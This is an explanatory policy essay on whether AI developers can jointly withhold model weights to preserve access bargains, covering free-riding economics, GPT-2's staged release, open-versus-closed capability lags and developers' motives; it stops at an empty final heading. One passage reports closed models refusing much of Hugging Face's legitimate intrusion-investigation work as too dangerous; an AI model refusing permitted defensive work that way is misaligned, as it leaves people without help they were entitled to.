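# How many AI developers must join before withholding model weights works: holdouts and minimum-participation conditions

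## What withholding weights is meant to achieve, and why one release can undo it

An AI developer withholds a model's weights when it lets people use the model without giving them a copy. The weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine how the model turns an input into an output. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model. Some developers publish the weights for anyone to download, while others keep them on their own servers and sell access to the model.

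Developers withhold weights for several reasons, including profit and the fear of misuse. Some also appear in proposals for international agreements on AI, where access to a model can be used in bargaining. Many governments want access to a *frontier model*, one at or near the highest capability any developer has reached, but few can build their own. Those who control such models could offer access in return for limits on what other governments do with AI. The offer loses its value if somebody else gives an equivalent model away, so the idea depends on an *open-release restraint*, a decision or promise by developers not to publish the weights of models above some capability level.

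### What a developer gives up by publishing

An *open-weight model* is one whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. People often call such models "open source", but that term usually overstates how open they are. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts, most developers who publish weights withhold the training code and data, and some attach restrictive licences.

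The main alternative to publishing a model's weights is to offer access through an API (application programming interface), which lets a customer's software send requests to a model on the developer's servers and get answers back. Some APIs also let customers fine-tune the model, or train it further on their own data, but the weights stay on the developer's servers. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) describes how a developer that hosts a model can watch how people use it, limit the number of requests, cut off a customer, repair a safeguard or retire the model. The developer can do none of this with a downloaded copy. Whoever holds the copy can strip out the safety training, compress the model to run on cheaper hardware, connect it to other software and pass it on without the developer's knowledge.

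A developer that hosts its own model can switch it off for every user, which nobody can do once the weights are on other people's machines. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) recounts that on 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic it needed a licence before any foreign person could use two of its models, Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic could not check each user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for all customers worldwide. On 30 June the company announced that the department had lifted the controls and that it would begin restoring access the next day (notice reproduced in Willison, 2026).

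Publication is irreversible because the copies are identical to the original and nobody knows where they all are. Hosting sites such as Hugging Face can delete a model, which stops many casual users but not someone who saved the file or knows somebody who did. Licence terms are a weak substitute for control. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites allegations that Meta's open-weight models were used for Chinese military purposes although the licence forbade it.

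Researchers are trying to make published models safer, for instance by filtering dangerous material out of the training data so that there is less for a malicious user to recover. If that works, it weakens the misuse argument for withholding weights but not the bargaining argument, because a government that can download a highly capable model, even a harmless one, has little need to make concessions for access.

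### The access bargain

An *access bargain* is an agreement in which states or firms accept limits on AI in return for access to advanced models or their benefits. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of treaty proposals, treats sharing AI resources and technology as an incentive for states that are not at the forefront of development. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists restrictions on open-source release, along with export controls and security requirements, among the nonproliferation measures that countries might enforce together, and connects such agreements with sharing benefits.

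Suppose a group of developers, backed by their governments, offers a country with no frontier developer the use of their best model. In return, the country must not train large models of its own and must admit inspectors to its data centres. If its government values access at 10 and puts the burden of these limits at 4 on the same scale, it comes out 6 ahead and signs. Now suppose a developer outside the group publishes the weights of an equally good model. The government can get the same 10 without signing, so the agreement would only add the burden of 4. It has no reason to join, and it has a reason to leave if it has already joined.

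The government might reject the deal even if the free model is worse than the negotiated one. If it values the free model at 7, negotiated access adds only 3, which is less than the burden of the limits. These figures are invented, and they leave out things that a download does not supply, such as the specialised hardware that the largest models need. Developers could still offer hardware and technical help after a rival's release, but they could no longer bargain with the model itself.

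The US government has reasoned similarly about chips. According to *Geopolitical Considerations*, part of a 2024 report by NTIA, the federal telecommunications agency, rival countries could use American open models instead of paying to build their own. They would then not need the same investment in semiconductors that US export controls are meant to obstruct. NTIA also described the opposite theory, that freely available American models build goodwill among allies and developing countries and draw them into an American technical ecosystem. On that theory, a government gains more influence by giving models away than by trading access to them. NTIA described the added military risk from open models as unknown, and the access bargain for frontier AI remains a proposal, so neither theory has been tested much.

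The June shutdown showed that a provider can withdraw access, which gives it a means of enforcing the limits it bargained for. But a government that relies on this access will also notice that it could lose a model overnight because of a decision in Washington, even if it has kept every promise. That risk makes a downloaded copy more attractive than hosted access to an equally good model, so a release by a developer outside the agreement would damage the bargain more than a comparison of capabilities would suggest.

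### Free-riding and the weakest link

Each developer that withholds weights gives up the users, outside improvements and reputation that an open release can bring. Its restraint helps preserve the value of access as something to offer, and every party that wants an agreement can draw on that value, whether or not it held anything back. This allows *free-riding*, which here means gaining from others' restraint without practising it. A developer that publishes while its rivals withhold gains the customers who want a model they can download, and it still benefits from whatever safety the others' agreements produce, for as long as those agreements last.

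Economists call a benefit of this sort a public good: nobody can be shut out of it, and one person's enjoyment leaves no less for the next. How badly free-riding damages a public good depends on how individual contributions combine. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, separated three rules. Write x₁, x₂ and so on for what each member of a group contributes, and X for the amount of the good that everyone then gets:

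- under summation, X is the total of all the contributions;
- under the weakest-link rule, X is the smallest single contribution;
- under the best-shot rule, X is the largest.

A dyke around an island is a weakest-link good, because the sea comes in at the lowest stretch however high the rest is. The economist Scott Barrett applied these distinctions to relations between states in *Why Cooperate?* (2007). Anomaly (2009), reviewing the book, uses polio eradication as the weakest-link example, because one country that fails to eliminate the disease leaves all the others exposed to it. Cutting greenhouse gases is different, because a country as small as Monaco can abstain without noticeably affecting the result.

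Withholding weights closely follows the weakest-link rule. The best model anyone has published sets the level of capability available to everyone. Withholding protects the gap between that level and the frontier, and the least restrained developer determines the size of that gap. If nine developers withhold their weights and a tenth publishes a frontier model, the protection is the same as if all ten had published. A developer that could not train such a model makes no difference whether or not it joins, so the number that must join depends on how many developers could train and release one.

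Hirshleifer showed that weakest-link goods suffer much less from underprovision than ordinary public goods do, which is encouraging on its face. Experiments in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (Harrison and Hirshleifer, 1989) supported this, with the least free-riding under the weakest-link rule. People free-ride less because a neighbour's extra effort can't make up for their own neglect, so an islander who neglects his stretch of dyke floods his own house.

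It is doubtful how far that comfort extends to AI developers. The islander wants a dry island more than he wants to save the labour. A company that earns its living from open releases may care little whether governments on the other side of the world sign an access bargain, and it may prefer a world full of free models. It would then have no loss of its own to deter it from releasing. Barrett covered mutual restraint, "agreeing what states ought not to do", in a separate chapter from weakest links. The weakest-link rule describes how one release determines the result for everybody, but it does not guarantee that whoever could make that release has any stake in holding back.

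### GPT-2, 2019

The best-documented early attempt to withhold a language model ran into this problem within a year. On 14 February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model with 1.5 billion parameters that could write fluent paragraphs on almost any subject. OpenAI explained in *Better language models and their implications* (2019) that it feared large-scale production of deceptive, biased or abusive text. It therefore withheld the full model's weights, training data and training code, and published only a version less than a tenth of the size. It acknowledged that other researchers could reproduce and publish the work, but it hoped to limit how many did so at first and to allow time for discussion.

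In May OpenAI began what it called staged release, publishing larger versions one at a time while selected research partners studied the biggest. By August, when it published a version about half the full size, it had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, none of which had published a full-size model. Hugging Face and a team from the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence and the University of Washington had also adopted staged release. Connor Leahy, an independent replicator, explained in *Addendum* that he would keep his version private, partly because somebody might use it as a shortcut to a stronger one. So for six months a handful of organisations and individuals held back without a written agreement, which is more than a pessimist about free-riding would have predicted.

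Soon afterwards Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues, in *OpenGPT-2*, put the weights of a full-size replica online. Two master's students at Brown University with no earlier experience in language modelling had built it. They adapted code from the Washington team's model, rebuilt the training data by collecting web pages that Reddit users had linked to, and estimated the computing cost at about $50,000. Because their model performed about as well as the original on most tests, the other replicators' decision to withhold their weights now protected very little.

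OpenAI released the full GPT-2 in November, nine months after the announcement. It presented the release as the last step of its original plan and did not say that the replica had prompted it. It reported no strong evidence of misuse and acknowledged that motivated actors could replicate such models without any release. The delay allowed some months of study, which was roughly what OpenAI had intended.

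GPT-2 is an imperfect guide to the present. Leading models now cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, so two students cannot repeat the exercise. The parties able to undo a restraint are far fewer and far richer, but they exist. In July 2026 the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K3 approached the performance of the leading American models, as Axios reported in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). That month the UK's AI Security Institute estimated that leading open models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones in cyber skills, as cited by Hedlin (2026) in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*. Withholding any given model also becomes less effective over time, because training an equivalent gets cheaper. By January 2026 a developer could train a model of GPT-2's quality in about three hours for $73,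 compared with about $43,000 in 2019, according to a note reproduced by Willison (2026).

### The case for publishing

The Brown students thought that publishing was not only possible but right, because large language models were the best available tool for detecting machine-written text. Many people in the industry now defend open release on broader grounds. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a letter of 24 July whose signatories include Google, Meta and OpenAI, argues that open weights let universities and small firms build on advanced models without training their own, keep prices down through competition, and free customers from dependence on a single supplier. It concedes that a developer loses control of weights once it releases them, but argues that defenders need models as good as the attackers' and that relying on a few closed systems creates single points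 of failure that outsiders cannot inspect. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) also warns of concentrated power, and reports that when Hugging Face investigated an intrusion into its systems that July, closed models refused much of the work as too dangerous and a Chinese open-weight model helped to finish it. China's leader, Xi Jinping, called for the encouragement of open source the same month, though Webster's *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (2026) points out that he asked for security and controllability in the same speech. Even Amodei, whose company Anthropic did not sign the letter, rejects a ban in *Our position on open-weights models* (2026) and describes open models without dangerous capabilities as a public good. A developer that declines to join a restraint may therefore have concluded that open release does more good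 than harm, and an offer designed to win over a free-rider may not persuade it.

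## Measuring what withholding still protects

The value of an access bargain depends on how far open-weight models trail closed ones, whose developers keep the weights. The usual measure is the *open lag*, the number of months an open-weight model takes to match a capability after it first appears in a closed model. Most 2026 estimates are between two and seven months. A government may take two months just to arrange its access, but seven months would give it time to find and repair many security flaws.

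### Calculating the lag

Suppose a developer publishes an open-weight model on date D, and T is the earliest date on which any closed model scored at least as high on some benchmark. The open-weight model's lag is D − T. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) applied this formula to a widely used index of model capability.

For example, the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K2.6, released on 20 April 2026, scored 151.6 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research organisation Epoch AI compiles from many benchmarks. Google's closed Gemini 3 Pro, released on 18 November 2025, scored 153.5, so Kimi K2.6 lagged closed models by at least five months. But Epoch's confidence interval for Kimi K2.6 runs from 148.4 to 159.3. A score at the bottom of that interval would put it below GPT-5, released in August 2025, and a score at the top would put it above GPT-5.4 Pro, which was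 then six weeks old. Some of this error is probably common to all the models and cancels out when they are compared, but the lag of any single model is still a rough figure, and an average over several is more reliable.

The difference in capability can also be large even when the lag is short. In June 2026 GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored 51 on the index that yaroslavvb used, which put it 3.4 months behind GPT-5.4. The best closed model by then, Claude Fable 5, scored 60.

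The lag between open and closed models grows until somebody publishes a better open model. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, found that Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November. No stronger open model had followed by 3 December, so it was then 93 days behind. The lag measured on an open model's release day is therefore the smallest advantage that a buyer of closed access will have until a better one is released.

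### What the measurements show

Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that open-weight models lagged the leading models in general capability by an average of three months. In May 2026, it estimated a lag of four months for models since January, or 8 points on its index, which is about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that the gap had narrowed to 5 points by 1 September and that it resets with every release cycle.

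Raschka's December figures are the newest. He used an index that the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis built for comparisons over time, and counted only closed models that the public could use. On 3 December the best open model scored 337 and the best closed one, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. The best American open model, Amazon Ergo, scored 323 and was 177 days behind. Earlier open models had lagged by 71 days (Llama 3.1 405B, in 2024), 130 days (DeepSeek-R1) and 95 days (Kimi K3) on release, so the lag has not shrunk steadily.

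In June, Dborin (2026), in *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026*, fitted a line to the lag on another Artificial Analysis index and found that it would reach zero on 3 December. He distrusted the result because the average lag stayed flat at just under five months when he repeated the exercise on 18 separate benchmarks. When the day came, Raschka measured a lag of 93 days. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, explain that such trends mislead because no fixed set of benchmarks suits models from several years. Old models all score near the bottom of a new test and new models all score near the top of an old one, so the differences within each group shrink.

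*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), measures the lag in cyber skills. AISI gave models 70 short tasks, such as working out what a piece of compiled software does, with five attempts at each. It also tested them on The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. The open model GLM-5.2 matched closed models four months older on the short tasks and one nearly seven months older on the simulated attack. AISI trusts the longer figure less because it had fewer tests of that kind. Its internal tests from January to September 2025 had found that open models lagged by six to ten months, so the gap had narrowed. But two closed models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, had made an unusually large jump in April 2026, and AISI warned that its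 figures could not be used to predict whether open models would do the same.

Kimi K3 was an early test of that. AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), examined the model in July, shortly before its developer Moonshot was due to publish the weights. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) shows that it was well ahead of other open models and well short of the jump. On ExploitBench, which starts from a known flaw in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine and scores how far a model gets towards a working attack, Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 24%. The most serious outcome is arbitrary code execution, where the attacker can run any program on the target. Kimi K3 achieved this on none of the 41 flaws, while the most capable models achieved it on 20 on average. On The Last Ones, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average,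 compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two strongest closed models had completed it in six and seven.

The two institutes called these findings preliminary. Their overall cyber score for Kimi K3 came from ExploitBench alone, and the simulated network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms.

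Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, came closer in August. Writing for Anthropic, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues concluded that it could build complete attacks on its own, as Mythos Preview had done about five months earlier (*GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, 2026). In October Epoch put the same model six to seven months behind on cyber skills overall (reported by Barry in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). The security firm Irregular tested it on 13 multi-stage attacks, and it completed three at least once, which was the best result Irregular had recorded for an open model but still behind the leaders (AsiaOne, *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*, 2026). Anthropic sells closed models and has a commercial reason to stress the dangers of open ones, but its finding is compatible with the others because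 a model can gain an ability months before it can use it reliably.

### Why the estimates differ

GLM-5.2 is a good case for comparison because several groups, including CAISI, tested it within weeks of its release in June 2026. CAISI's results are in *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026).

| What the test covered | Closed model that GLM-5.2 matched | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| General index (yaroslavvb) | GPT-5.4 | 3.4 months |
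| Short cyber tasks (UK AISI) | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| Cyber benchmarks (CAISI) | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| Overall capability (CAISI) | GPT-5.2 | 6 months |
| Simulated network attack (UK AISI) | Claude Opus 4.5 | just under 7 months |

Part of the spread comes from the tests. On a public set of programming problems, CAISI found GLM-5.2 only 6 points behind GPT-5.5 (75 to 81). On PortBench, which CAISI wrote and has not published, the difference was 36 points (42 to 78). Developers can train on public questions, deliberately or by accident, but not on questions they have never seen. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2 between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 on coding, which would imply a lag of two months at most, but on CAISI's own programming test the model fell well below the older Opus 4.6. Easy tests also make the weaker model look closer to the stronger one, because both score near the maximum.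 On a set of competition mathematics problems, GLM-5.2 scored 98.6% and GPT-5.5 scored 100%.

An average can also hide differences between abilities that matter separately. Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, which gives credit for partial progress, but it never took full control of a target. eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 was level with a closed rival at finding flaws, 84.5 to 83.8, but far behind at exploiting them, 54.4 to 78.0. A government could do about as well with the downloadable model if it wanted to repair its own software, but not if it wanted offensive tools. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that open models were about seven months behind in September on visual and spatial reasoning, which Epoch tested with photographs of half-built IKEA furniture.

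The lag also depends on which closed models are counted. Raschka measures it from the date the public can first use a closed model, and he notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private. If an access bargain included unreleased models, the buyer's lead would be longer than any published lag.

Closed models run behind filters that block dangerous requests, but AISI and CAISI tested the capabilities of American models with those filters off. The published gap in cyber skills therefore reflects what the models can do without filters. A government that received the ordinary filtered product might get much less, so an access agreement has to specify which version it covers. The tests may slightly understate what the open models can do. CAISI left GLM-5.2's trained-in refusals in place, although anyone who holds the weights can remove them, and AISI made no special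 effort to get the best performance out of the open models it tested.

### What a download does not supply

Even at zero lag, a government that downloads a model still has to run it. *Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities Are Real* (Park, 2026) reports that Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. At one byte per parameter, as in the number format CAISI used for GLM-5.2, the weights would need 2,800 gigabytes of memory. Nvidia's H200, one of the chips CAISI used, has 141 gigabytes, so the weights alone would fill 20 of them, and handling users' requests would take more memory. Compressing the model to half a byte per parameter would cut the number of chips for the weights to ten, probably with some loss of quality. Webster estimates that the hardware to run the most capable open models at full capacity costs millions of dollars.

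A government without such hardware can rent it. Fireworks, a company that hosts open models, processes over 40 trillion tokens (short pieces of text) a day, which Cloutier and colleagues put at twice the volume of OpenAI's API at the end of March. Renting brings back some dependence on a provider, but a customer that loses one host can take the same weights to another. The hardware needed for a given level of performance also falls over time. Epoch found in August 2025 that models small enough for consumer graphics chips matched frontier performance within a year.

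Running a model well takes skill, too. CAISI checked its installation of GLM-5.2 by reproducing scores published by Z.ai, and the model's mathematics scores fell by 5–10% when CAISI left out a prompt Z.ai had supplied. The provider of a hosted service handles this setup and replaces the model when a better one is ready. A downloaded model stays the same, which AISI counts as a benefit, but its owner has no right to the next version.

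Models with downloadable weights are cheaper to use. AISI calculated that, at list prices, one long run on its simulated network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. A developer that withholds its weights and offers access instead may have to subsidise that access to compete.

### From months to the value of an offer

As an illustration, suppose a government gains 1 unit of value from each month in which it can use a frontier model with no downloadable equal. It gains another 2 units from hosting, support and updates over the life of each model, and loses 5 units from the limits it must accept in return. If the lag is L months and the government waits d months after a closed model's release before it can use it, the offer is worth (L − d) + 2, or 2 if the wait is as long as the lag.

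| Open lag | Value with immediate access | Value after a two-month wait |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 5 | 3 |
| 6 months | 8 | 6 |
| 12 months | 14 | 12 |

If the lag is three months, the government breaks even with immediate access and refuses the deal if it has to wait two months. If the lag is six or twelve months, it accepts either way. With the two-month wait, the deal is worth signing only if the lag exceeds five months.

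A wait of that length is realistic. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, and DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *CISA now has full Mythos Preview access, people familiar say* that the US government's own cyber defence agency, CISA, got full access only around 10 June. A foreign government could easily wait longer.

Real buyers would fall in different rows of the table. Three months is close to Raschka's December figure for the best open model, so a government that wants a general-purpose model and can run Kimi K3.1 Pro would have little reason to accept the limits. A government that cares mainly about cyber skills, where Epoch's latest estimate is six to seven months, might sign. A country that has only consumer hardware and no host it trusts would be closer to the twelve-month row.

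The example's weakest assumption is that every month is equally valuable. For cyber defence, the early months are probably the most valuable. The organisations to which Anthropic gave early access to Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software, and each one they repaired before attackers had a similar model was a lasting gain. A month's lead also matters more when progress is faster. Using data on the length of tasks models can complete, Mozilla estimated that open models lag closed ones by 4.4 months and that the task length closed models can handle doubles every 5.5 months. Closed models could therefore handle tasks 2^(4.4/5.5), or 1.74, times as long as open models could. If task length doubled twice as fast, the same lag would mean tasks three times as long. But a ministry that wants a model to translate documents gains nothing from a lead once open models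 translate well enough.

The same arithmetic gives a rough value for additional restraint. Suppose that in December 2026 every Chinese developer had stopped publishing new weights while American developers continued as before. Kimi K3.1 Pro would have remained available, so the lag would have grown by a day each day until an American open model overtook it. If later American releases trailed the frontier by as much as Amazon Ergo did, the lag would then have settled at about six months or more. In the example with a two-month wait, that lag would double the value of the offer from 3 to 6 and make it worth accepting.

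## Listing the developers whose release would matter

For every Chinese developer to stop publishing weights at the same time, at least eight companies would each have to decide to stop. Companies in the United States and France also publish capable models. To protect an access bargain, a negotiator has to know which companies could publish a model good enough to damage the bargain, and what each would give up by withholding its weights.

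The table lists sixteen developers. Models from 2024 or 2025 are weak evidence of what those companies could publish today, so a negotiator should update those rows first. Most of the motives are inferences from what each company sells.

| Developer | Country | Notable open-weight model | Is its best model open? | Likely motive to publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot | China | Kimi K3.1 Pro, November 2026 | Yes | Too few chips to serve demand; foreign users |
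| Z.ai | China | GLM-5.3, August 2026 | Yes | Reputation; foreign users |
| DeepSeek | China | V4-Pro, April 2026 | Yes, in April | Reputation; users wary of its own service |
| Alibaba | China | Qwen3.8, promised in July 2026 | Mixed; Max models closed | Cloud sales |
| MiniMax | China | M2, October 2025 | Yes, in 2025 | Reputation; foreign users |
| Xiaomi | China | MiMo-V2.5-Pro, 2026 | Probably | Reputation |
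| Tencent | China | Hunyuan-Large, November 2024 | Mixed | Cloud sales |
| ByteDance | China | Seed-OSS-36B, August 2025 | No | Reputation among researchers |
| Amazon | US | Ergo, December 2026 | Probably | Cloud and chip sales |
| Thinking Machines | US | Inkling 2 Small, late 2026 | Unclear | Sales of fine-tuning |
| Meta | US | Muse Spark Open, October 2026 | No | Reputation; wide use of its models |
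| Reflection AI | US | Beam, October 2026 | Yes | Demand for American open models |
| Nvidia | US | Nemotron 3 Ultra, 2026 | Probably | Chip sales |
| OpenAI | US | gpt-oss-120b, August 2025 | No | Customers who must run models themselves |
| Google | US | Gemma series, since 2024 | No | Developers' loyalty; cloud sales |
| Mistral | France | Mistral Large 4, late 2026 | Probably | European users who want control |

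The list omits Anthropic because it has never published the weights of a Claude model. Negotiators still need to account for it, along with OpenAI and Google, because any company with a frontier model could eliminate the lag between closed and open models within hours by publishing its weights. These companies make their money from closed access, so they would lose little revenue by promising to withhold their best weights.

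### The Chinese developers

Moonshot matters most at present. It announced the 2.8-trillion-parameter Kimi K3 on 17 July 2026 and published the weights on 27 July. At that point only two models scored higher on Artificial Analysis's general index, according to Xinhua's *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026). Those models, Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, were both closed.

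Its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, came closer still, scoring 55 on that index when it went on sale through Moonshot's API on 23 October. Only Claude Opus 5.5 scored higher, at 58 (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*). GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Fable 5.1 each scored 53. Moonshot promised the weights by 4 November and released them that day. In both cases, Moonshot gave less than two weeks' notice that a near-frontier model would become downloadable. That was long enough for the British and American institutes to run some tests on K3, but too short for anyone to negotiate a restraint.

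Z.ai published GLM-5.3 in August, and Amazon still used it to represent Z.ai in a comparison on 1 December. A commenter on *how far behind are open models* dates DeepSeek's V4-Pro to 24 April. It was 2.2 months behind the closed models, the smallest gap yaroslavvb had recorded by June. DeepSeek then released V4.1 Flash in October.

Alibaba is harder to classify because it has published many Qwen models but has sold its largest, the Max series, only as a hosted service. In July it showed a preview of Qwen3.8, with 2.4 trillion parameters, and announced that it would soon publish the weights. A negotiator should record such an announcement separately from a release, since the company can still be persuaded not to publish. Alibaba's models also have unusual reach because so many people build on them. According to Hugging Face data cited by Xinhua, users had built more variants of its models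 than of Google's and Meta's combined.

The case for listing the remaining four Chinese companies is weaker. yaroslavvb names MiniMax, with DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai, among the companies whose releases narrowed open models' lag. Inferse's *Open-Weight Models in 2026* includes Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5-Pro, but it lists 178 open models, and inclusion doesn't show that a model is near the frontier. Tencent and ByteDance have published models and run large closed services. They can afford to train much stronger models, which is a better reason to list them than their releases so far.

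### The American and European developers

Until October 2026, American open models hardly affected the open lag. In *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, Lambert (2026) counted more than 20 Chinese open-weight models that were better than the best Western one before Meta released Muse Spark Open and Reflection AI released Beam that month. He judged that the two releases had cut the gap between American and Chinese open models roughly in half.

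Amazon (2026) published the most useful comparison when it released Ergo on 1 December. Amazon ran most of the tests itself, and the last column covers software tasks from its own businesses that it had kept out of Ergo's training data.

| Model | DeepSWE (public coding test) | Terminal-Bench 4.0 (command-line work) | Amazon's private software tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 77.9 | 63.3 | 58.6 |
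| Amazon Ergo | 74.2 | 46.2 | 65.4 |
| GLM-5.3 | 69.5 | 36.9 | 44.3 |
| Inkling 2 Small | 67.3 | 12.9 | 51.3 |
| Mistral Large 4 | 59.1 | 30.1 | 39.4 |
| Muse Spark Open | 56.6 | 5.1 | 28.1 |
| Beam | 42.0 | 4.5 | 26.4 |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 3.7 | 0.0 | 4.1 |
| Best closed model tested | 75.2 | 65.2 | 85.3 |

The order of the companies depends on the test. On command-line work, Moonshot's model scores almost as high as the best closed models, and without it the best open score would fall from 63 to 46. On Amazon's private tasks, Amazon's Ergo leads the open models, so withdrawing Moonshot's model would not change the best open score. An access bargain about software engineering might therefore need Amazon as much as Moonshot. On Terminal-Bench Science, a test of scientific work, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 35.7 and Ergo 21.3, while Claude Fable 5.2 scored 70.2, so neither company could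 do much damage there yet.

Amazon chose the tests and left out DeepSeek, Alibaba and several others, so its table probably overstates Ergo's standing. EconoTimes' *Amazon's Ergo Tops U.S. Open-Weight Agent Rankings at 1,108* (2026) reports that an independent ranking of models on agent tasks put Ergo fourth among open models and 32nd overall. Inkling 2 Small, from the start-up Thinking Machines, was only four points behind it.

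Nemotron 3 Ultra scores so low that Nvidia's signature would currently add no protection. Nvidia could quickly release a stronger model, however, since it makes the chips that most other developers need. OpenAI's and Google's open models are much weaker than their closed ones, and each company would have to reverse its profitable policy of keeping its best models closed before it could harm an access bargain.

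### Meta's shift

Meta built much of its standing in AI on Llama, a series of models that anyone could download. During 2026 it stopped publishing the weights of its best models by default. On 2 September it released Muse Spark 1.3 and would not say whether it would also publish the weights (Constantin, 2026, *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*). By 12 October it had a stronger model, Muse Wonder, which it described as a match for ChatGPT and Claude, and Constantin again found no decision on the weights (2026, *Meta says its new Muse model has reached the AI frontier*).

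Three days later Meta published Muse Spark Open. PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) identifies it as version 1.2, so Meta released a model older than both version 1.3 and Muse Wonder. Kitson (2026), in *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*, reports that Meta wants to keep Muse Wonder proprietary and that Alexandr Wang, who leads its AI work, cited security and performance.

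Meta also has a procedure that could stop a release, because its risk framework sets thresholds that a future model could fail to meet. *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) says that Muse Spark Open met them, and that Meta gave it extra safety training because the weights would be public.

*Meta's Muse models reach the AI frontier* (Forlini, 2026), in *Fortune*, drew a gloomier conclusion about Meta, presenting it as the party whose refusal would defeat any coordinated attempt to slow AI development. That may be right about the speed of development. But Meta already does roughly what a restraint on open releases would require, since it publishes the weights of an older model and withholds those of its best. It hasn't promised to continue, so it is an *uncommitted developer*, one that is able to publish a relevant model and free to do so. Promising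 would mean giving up an option that Meta isn't currently using.

### Why companies give models away

Moonshot's strongest motive for releasing weights is probably a shortage of computing power. Krywko (2026) reports in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* that Moonshot stopped accepting new subscriptions three days after unveiling K3 because demand had overwhelmed its servers. Once the weights are public, companies with spare chips can serve the customers Moonshot would have turned away. The Chinese financial news agency 财联社 (2026) reported in *月之暗面全面开源Kimi K3，30分钟登顶开源社区趋势榜* that on the day of release, Alibaba's cloud business offered K3 on chips of its own design, Huawei announced support on its Ascend chips, and the foreign hosting companies Nebius, Baseten and Fireworks were also running it.

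Moonshot may earn nothing from those customers, but it gains users and recognition. It also gives up less than a company with ample hardware would, because it lacked the capacity to serve many of them itself. If this is the main motive, American limits on chip exports to China encourage Chinese companies to publish their weights, and so weaken the access bargain that closed American models might support.

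Foreign hosting also lets customers use a Chinese model without trusting a Chinese service. A European bank that would never send its documents to a server in Beijing can run K3 on its own machines or rent it from a company it trusts. *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (People's Daily, 2026) makes the same point about users with strict privacy requirements. But some buyers distrust the model itself. *Latest open artifacts (#25)* (Brand and Lambert, 2026) describes an order from the US Department of Homeland Security that keeps both DeepSeek and its models out of federal civilian procurement, so downloading the weights wouldn't help an American agency.

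That mistrust gives American companies an opening. Amazon said it released Ergo partly because customers had asked for an open-weight model from an American provider (Mzekandaba (2026), *AWS unveils open-weight AI model Ergo*). If Chinese developers stopped releasing weights, the competitors these customers want to avoid would be gone, but the customers would still want models they can control.

Amazon also has hardware to rent alongside its free model, Ergo, which anyone can download but which Amazon designed to run well on its own Trainium chips. Millward (2026), in *AWS Launches Amazon Ergo As Partners See Open-Weight AI Opportunity*, reports that Ergo produces more than 400 tokens a second on Amazon's standard cloud service and 2,200 in a limited preview on newer chips. Customers who start with the free weights may end up renting Amazon's hardware for this speed. Nvidia can profit more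 simply, since almost any popular open model increases demand for chips.

The value of reputation is harder to measure, but Chinese companies and officials clearly care about it. Moonshot's founder, Yang Zhilin, told the Communist Party newspaper People's Daily that developers around the world now use Chinese open models as a benchmark. The newspaper also reported that, by mid-November, Chinese models had led weekly usage for 29 weeks in a row on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many companies' models. They processed 119.1 trillion tokens there in the week of 9 November. A company that stopped releasing weights could lose some of that attention within one release cycle, and perhaps some official goodwill too.

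### What might persuade them to stop

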